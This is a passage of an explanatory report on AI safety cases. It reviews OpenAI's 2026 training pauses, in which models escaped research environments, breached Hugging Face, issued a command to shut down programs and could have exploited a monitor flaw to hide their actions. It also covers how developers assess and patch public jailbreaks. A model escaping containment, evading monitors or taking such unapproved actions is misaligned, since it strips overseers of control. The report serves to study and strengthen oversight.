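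**Internal use of the long-running model.** The failed claim was that OpenAI's tests before internal use covered the ways the model might misbehave. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that tests meant for shorter tasks had missed what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI's controls had also checked actions one at a time, although a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

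OpenAI paused access, added new tests, trained the model further and improved its monitoring. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

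The replay is modest evidence because OpenAI did not say how many situations it replayed or how many actions were caught, and it had designed the safeguards in response to the same failures. It also noted that the model might not attempt the same thing in each replay. One miss that it rated as low in severity was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on one machine, which failed only because it timed out. The weeks of later use are better evidence because they could reveal failures that OpenAI had not designed the safeguards to catch.

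OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If that is right, a safety case for internal use cannot rest on test results alone. It must also include the claim that access is narrow enough, and monitoring good enough, for staff to find new failures before those failures cause serious harm.

OpenAI's August pause had two reasons. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face, which disproved the claim that OpenAI's research environments would contain its models. It also showed that OpenAI had misjudged where the danger lay. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run that used tools. This is the same kind of error as leaving a route to harm out of claim 2 of the small case. The second reason was Astra's possible Critical rating, the subject of OpenAI's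 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Older evidence that an environment can contain a model is weaker if the model is better at hacking.

During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened and red-teamed the environments and extended its monitoring. It now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the monitored computation, not counting research delays. Some Astra work resumed under the new rules, but much of it stayed on hold until engineers could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI did not publish the red-teaming results or the standard that an environment had to meet.

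One of the new rules resembles the starting assumption of a safety case. When the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI lacked support for a claim it needed before going ahead with its largest planned training run. It wanted more evidence of alignment, and planned to get it from smaller training runs and evaluations that would also test the safeguards. Sam Altman gave a blunter reason. He told the journalist Alex Heath, as quoted by thezvi, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

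Smaller training runs are cheaper and safer to learn from, but they are an imperfect guide to larger ones. OpenAI argues that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, so a larger model might behave in ways that smaller ones did not. A safety case for a larger run would have to explain why results from smaller runs should apply to it. In the August post, OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough.

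**The September halt.** Containment failed again about a month after OpenAI described its stronger controls. OpenAI had designed them so that a single breach of a workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet, but a configuration error gave a research model limited access.

The monitoring claim held up better. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

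Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, and they escaped the environments. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access during frontier training. According to The Tribune, OpenAI reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it.

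This finding does not rule out a route that takes skill to use, or an easy route that the monitors would notice. For a route that takes skill, a safety case would have to explain why the models in training were unlikely to have that skill or to acquire it before the next review. An easy route that the monitors would notice is acceptable only if staff can respond in time.

The exercise also revealed an assumption about third-party software. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reported that Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's containment could therefore depend on the release schedule of a project it doesn't run.

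### The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found

On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. They had found these in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

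That weakness counts against the monitoring claim, which OpenAI's argument relies on most when containment fails. A monitoring log from before the fix that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seemed at the time, because it might have missed some of what agents did. The report does not mean that agents used the vulnerability.

A week later, OpenAI offered evidence for the other side. Business Today reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

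The timing is encouraging because 30 hours is plenty of time to stop a run. But OpenAI built the new system after the incident, and the agents in the recording were not trying to evade it. The September breach is a better test because nobody had planned it. Even if both tests were fair, a system that catches only half of such events would pass both a quarter of the time. OpenAI could better estimate how often the system catches breaches by staging many hidden ones of different kinds and having outsiders design some of them.

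### Safety cases in the strict sense

Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case as an argument about deploying a system. If a safety case can also be about training a system, OpenAI's September guidelines are instructions for writing one. They are not a safety case themselves because they aren't about a particular model or training run. As with any checklist, a developer could follow every guideline and still be left with too much risk.

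The posts of 20 July and 18 August are closer in one way, because they give evidence about particular systems. But OpenAI set no risk limit in either and did not explain why the evidence was enough to resume. In a strict safety case for the October restart, OpenAI might have claimed that the chance of a model damaging an outside system before the next review was below a stated figure. It would then have explained how containment, alignment and monitoring supported that figure, and how likely all three were to fail together.

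OpenAI may have written such arguments internally, since by November it listed safety cases among its new processes. Almost any safety case for training would need to claim that the training did not encourage covert behaviour, which is one of the claims Apollo Research agreed to examine.

METR and Redwood could report weaknesses because OpenAI had let them examine its internal system. Other outsiders can check only some of the facts. An organisation that received a warning from OpenAI can compare it with its own records, and anyone can look up the Brotli flaw. The public cannot check how many bad actions the monitors missed, how OpenAI rated their severity, or whether every workload that was supposed to stop did stop. The unalterable activity records that OpenAI recommends would help answer these questions, but only for investigators with permission to read them.

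The law does not fully close this gap. OpenAI's framework for meeting its legal duties in Europe and California applies to covered models it deploys externally, but to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The framework's risk assessment may therefore not cover a model that is still in training. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. If that body sets a common standard for training runs, assessors could check a developer's decision to resume training against a rule that the developer did not write alone.

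## Responding to a public jailbreak

Buhl and colleagues give an AISI example in which a response team consults the safety case after a jailbreak appears on social media, but they do not set out the steps the team would take. Suppose that four months after the small assistant's release, someone posts a jailbreak with a screenshot of a forbidden answer about biological weapons.

### From the post to a decision

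The team first tries to reproduce the result, because the screenshot could be fake or come from an older version of the assistant. If the method works, the team tries it on the hidden set of harmful requests, since one alarming answer doesn't show how many other harmful requests the method would work on. It repeats the test on every product that gives people access to the model, and searches its records for earlier use of the method. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to research and counter jailbreaks.

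The team then looks up which claims the jailbreak affects. Claim 3, that the model cannot give meaningful help with a severe network attack, still holds because the company also tested a copy fine-tuned to do hacking tasks. If the company had tested only a model that refused some of those tasks, the low scores might have reflected refusals rather than inability, and a jailbreak would put claim 3 in doubt too. Claim 4 depends directly on how long people need to get past the safeguards. Claim 5 includes the company's plan for new jailbreaks, which it will now use in a real incident for the first time.

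Next, the team checks whether the writer of the case already allowed for a jailbreak like this one. The evasion times behind claim 4 come from testers who found some jailbreaks that were then patched, so the risk estimate includes jailbreaks like those. The team compares the new one with them on how long a novice would need to obtain it, how many requests it gets answered, and how long it works before a patch stops it. A public jailbreak will usually look worse on the first measure, because a novice only has to find the post. If the writer recorded only that "some jailbreaks will be found", the comparison is useless, because any jailbreak would fit that description.

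If the new jailbreak is worse than the safety case allowed for, the team re-estimates the risk. It gives the method to several testers, measures how long they now take to get each answer, and enters the result in the uplift model. After a day or two, the team will have only a rough range for k, the factor by which the safeguards slow a novice down. If part of that range would put the uplift over the limit, the team should plan for that possibility while it continues testing.

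It can then choose among four responses.

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the safeguards alone | The estimate already covers this kind of jailbreak, and new tests agree | The method keeps working, and the team may have misjudged it |
| Patch | New training can teach the classifier or the model to stop the method in time | The assistant wrongly refuses more requests, and some old test results no longer apply |
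| Restrict access | A patch will take too long, and one feature or group of users accounts for most of the risk | Some legitimate users lose the feature |
| Withdraw the system | The risk will pass the limit before anything narrower can work | Everyone loses it |

CNAS's recommendations to the US government cover a similar range of measures, from patching a single jailbreak, through wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. A company's on-duty engineer can probably approve a patch, but the decision-maker has to approve restricting or withdrawing a product. The company should therefore name deputies who can give that approval at night or on weekends.

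Finally, the writer updates the case with the test results, the decision, who made it and why. This matters most when the team leaves the safeguards unchanged, because without a record the next team won't know that anyone examined the jailbreak. A patch changes the system, so the writer goes through the dependency list as after any other update. The team should keep some variations of the jailbreak out of training so it can later test whether the patch still works.

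### Three policies and a month to respond

Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer three policies. The developer tests the model and its safeguards first, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps testing the safeguards after release and gives testers months to search for jailbreaks. If it predicts from a test that the risk will exceed the limit, it corrects the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

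The second policy is necessary because far more people can look for jailbreaks after a release than before it. Most of them don't want to cause harm, but they may share what they find with someone who does.

The month in the third policy is the *grace period*, the time a developer allows itself to restore safety after safeguards weaken. Clymer and colleagues call its length arbitrary, and use a simulation to check that it isn't too long. In the simulation, novices begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. After many runs, the researchers plot how the annual rate of harm changes. With their example figures, the rate passes the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds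 within one month does so at least two months before that.

The delay exists because a jailbreak speeds up work that still takes months, and nobody benefits much on the first day. Harms that take only days would have no such delay, so the simulation supports a one-month grace period only for slow harms. The length of the delay also depends on example inputs that Clymer and colleagues chose, so each developer has to calculate its own delay.

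The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, or when. That is doubtful for a jailbreak posted on social media, because people who had never considered an attempt might see it. They would still need time to succeed, so their attempts would affect the later part of the curve more than the first weeks.

A more immediate problem is that risk begins to rise when a jailbreak becomes available, but the developer may not learn of it until later. If a method circulates privately for three weeks before someone posts it, a developer that needs a month from the post to respond will do so more than seven weeks after the method became available. Anthropic's ASL-3 report says the company tries to shorten this delay by paying $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets, and running more powerful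 classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks that the live ones missed.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend that developers practise their response before release. A drill measures how long the response actually takes. For example, the company could have a tester reveal a working jailbreak late on a Friday without warning the response team, then record how long the team takes to notice, reproduce the result, get approval and install a patch. If the response takes twelve days and the team spends nine of them waiting for approval, faster model training would barely help. A drill can also show that a planned response is impossible, perhaps because no one has built a way to switch off the assistant's biology answers without switching off the whole product.

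### The worked example after the jailbreak

Suppose the tests show that the posted jailbreak halves the extra time that the safeguards add. At k = 2, a novice spends one day on evasion for every day of progress. The jailbreak cuts the evasion time to half a day, so k falls to 1.5. The expected harm is now 10 × D × (0.5 × 0.006 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.07), or 0.26D a year. Subtracting the baseline of 0.07D leaves an uplift of 0.19D, above the limit of 0.15D.

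If the engineers had chosen the extra refusal training, k would have been 3 before the jailbreak, with two days of evasion for every day of progress. Halving the evasion time would lower k to 2 and raise the uplift from 0.03D to 0.11D. The assistant would still be within the limit, with the same margin that the weaker version had before the jailbreak.

The uplift takes six months to settle at these levels, because the most patient novices spend that long on an attempt and some of them started before the jailbreak appeared. The table below shows the uplift during those six months if people keep their progress, as in the simulation. It counts each success at the end of the attempt and includes the worst case, in which the safeguards stop working altogether.

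| Safeguards before | Effect of the jailbreak | Uplift before | After one month | Settled level | Passes the limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | Halves the extra time | 0.11D | 0.14D | 0.19D | 1.8 months |
| k = 3 | Halves the extra time | 0.03D | 0.06D | 0.11D | Never |
| k = 2 | Removes all of it | 0.11D | 0.19D | 0.33D | 0.5 months |
| k = 3 | Removes all of it | 0.03D | 0.14D | 0.33D | 1.2 months |

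A one-month grace period is short enough for the jailbreak in the post, even at k = 2. But claim C2.2.4 in the claim tree covers a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. At k = 2, such a failure would bring the uplift to the limit in about two weeks, so the company would have to respond twice as fast as it planned. At k = 3, it would have about five weeks to respond. The company could have missed this other advantage of the wider margin if it had compared only the uplift of the two versions.

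Patching the safeguards doesn't undo the help that people have already received. Suppose the safeguards fail completely at k = 2 and the company fully restores them after a month. The uplift would stay above the limit for more than two months after that, until enough of the novices who benefited had finished their attempts. The failure would add only about 0.02D of expected harm in total, because about two novices are at work at any time and each gains only half a month's progress. Averaged over the year, the uplift would be 0.13D, within the limit. The company therefore has to specify in the safety case whether the limit applies at every moment or to the year as a whole.

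### How fast a patch can work

Anthropic tested its ability to patch jailbreaks on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It divided them by date, had language models write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variations. On the later half, the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it in the product could take days.

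The new classifier also wrongly blocked more requests, raising the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce that rate by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

The result is encouraging, but the test doesn't closely match a public jailbreak. Anthropic trained on variations of thousands of attacks, while a response team may have only one. The later attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise, so many of them probably resembled the earlier ones. Real attackers would also try to get past the patch, which nobody in the later half of the exercise was doing. Anthropic expected that some new methods would get past such defences entirely.

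Anthropic wrote that it could often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that an attack on a more basic weakness might require weeks or months of work on a new defence. In the worked example, ten days is fast enough even if the safeguards fail completely at k = 2. Weeks or months would be too long, so the company would have to restrict access while engineers worked on the defence.

The plan also limits how often highly effective public jailbreaks can appear. Anthropic's expected ceiling is one day in every five to ten, or roughly 37 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak took ten days to fix, four to seven would reach that ceiling. For changes that could materially weaken the report's argument, Anthropic promised to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. This matches the month in the example safety case, but that doesn't show that a month is short enough.

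A team should also measure how useful the jailbroken answers are. Anthropic tested this for a jailbreak an expert had recently found. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours writing a plan to acquire an infectious virus. A third had only the internet, a third also had a model without safeguards, and the rest had the safeguarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them.

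Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than those with the jailbreak or only the internet. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the latter two groups, and concluded that this jailbreak made the model considerably less capable.

With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Early technical problems also disrupted the jailbreak group's work, though Anthropic gave that group an extra day to compensate and confirmed that people could use the tool. The trial is better evidence that the jailbreak did not restore the unguarded model's full usefulness than that it gave no help. Anthropic warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks, so a response team needs to run a similar trial for a new one. The team has to act before that trial is finished,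 and in the first days it should probably assume that jailbroken answers are as useful as unguarded ones.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Most jailbreaks won't justify a full risk estimate, so a team needs a quick way to decide which ones do. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which uses four criteria to score jailbreaks that involve cyberattacks. Anthropic also began developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that month.

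| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single target | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs great skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Only specialists could find it | Anyone can find it online |

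The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic's staff can raise the calculated level, for instance if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This draft has no one-month grace period for harms that can happen fast.

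If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to find. Like uplift, capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that helped someone discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

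CNAS proposes slightly different criteria, which include how long a jailbreak keeps working. It might last for one answer, through a whole conversation, or while a model carries out a long task on its own. Anthropic has no separate criterion for duration, although it could matter a great deal for a network attack that takes many steps.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published its own draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft has four similar ratings from zero to three and again gives most weight to capability gain. A jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, but ordinary security and platform rules should deal with it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

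Such a scale helps a team decide what to examine first and a company explain its judgement to others. It doesn't show whether a particular system is still within its risk limit. For the small assistant, the same jailbreak would push risk above the limit at k = 2 but not at k = 3, although the jailbreak's severity score would be the same.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 went off the market three days after its release on 9 June 2026 because of a dispute about the severity of one jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that on the evening of 11 June, Amazon gave administration officials a report showing how its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

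Accounts of the next day differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a threat to national security without giving details. Both accounts could be true, since officials had already been talking to Anthropic for hours that morning.

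Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. In its statement that day, Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately and covered its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

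The government therefore ordered a restriction based on nationality, and Anthropic suspended the models because it could not apply anything narrower. A drill might have revealed this gap, although few companies would have thought to practise for such an order.

Both sides agree that Amazon's report prompted the order, but they disagree about what the report showed. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Officials replied that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Her view is useful because she doesn't work for either side, but Anthropic showed her the report.

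Some of the reported motives for the order had little to do with the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to fears that China could use or copy the model. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, a condition Anthropic could not have met by fixing its safeguards.

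Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the severity. Weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders with access to the report could check the results.

Before the models returned, Anthropic added its stricter cyber classifier. It also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, share information about significant jailbreaks promptly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

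On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, ending a suspension of about 18 days. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

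It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered most. If CAISI already considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the new classifier can't have been the only reason for lifting the controls. The promises to the government, or two weeks for officials to study the evidence, may have mattered as much. Anthropic's account doesn't mention the condition about the government's own systems.

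FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 after the model's return and did not find one. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,500 attacks on each model tested, built from more than 60 publicly known techniques. The result supports Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but it provides little evidence about the new classifier because it includes no comparison with the version from before the suspension.

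### When a team explains an incident away

People who have spent months arguing that a system is safe will be tempted to fit any new jailbreak into that argument. They can call it narrow, say the safety case already allowed for it, or point out that weaker models do the same. Any of these can be a good reason to leave the safeguards alone, but they are also easy excuses for not fixing them.

Anthropic gave reasons of this kind in June. It had written at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, and it described Amazon's as minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding "as isolated" when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the severity. But on 12 June, officials had few ways to tell whether its argument was sound, because Anthropic had a new product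 to protect.

A developer can reduce this problem by deciding before release what would make it act. The company with the small assistant could write conditions like these into its case:

- If tests put k below 1.85, the team starts work on a patch and the case red team reviews the results.
- If they put it below 1.7, where the settled uplift reaches the limit, the decision-maker restricts access 30 days after the jailbreak appeared unless a tested patch is in place.
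- If the team has no reliable measurement after three days, it assumes that the safeguards have failed completely, and the deadline becomes 14 days.

The last condition preserves the safety case's starting assumption that the system is unsafe. It also removes any advantage in measuring slowly.

Fixed conditions still leave room for judgement in the measurements. Anthropic's staff can't lower a calculated severity level, but they can give capability gain a score of zero, which ends the scoring. In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do the same, so its own scale would probably have given the incident the lowest rating. The scale may still be sound, but it matters who assigns the scores. The case red team could score ordinary incidents. For more serious ones, CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce the jailbreak, test it on models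 from several developers and assess the severity themselves.

Conditions can also be too strict. A rule that any working jailbreak leads to withdrawal would be easy to apply, but no product would stay available for long. The June suspension cut off ordinary users and network defenders over a technique that Anthropic says revealed nothing unique to its strongest model. A company that writes its conditions in advance can weigh such disruption calmly, which is much harder under a 90-minute deadline.

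Outsiders also need to know the conditions for pulling a model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected. If Anthropic and the government had also agreed beforehand on what kind of jailbreak would justify pulling the model, and who would test for it, they could have spent 12 June checking Amazon's report against that standard.
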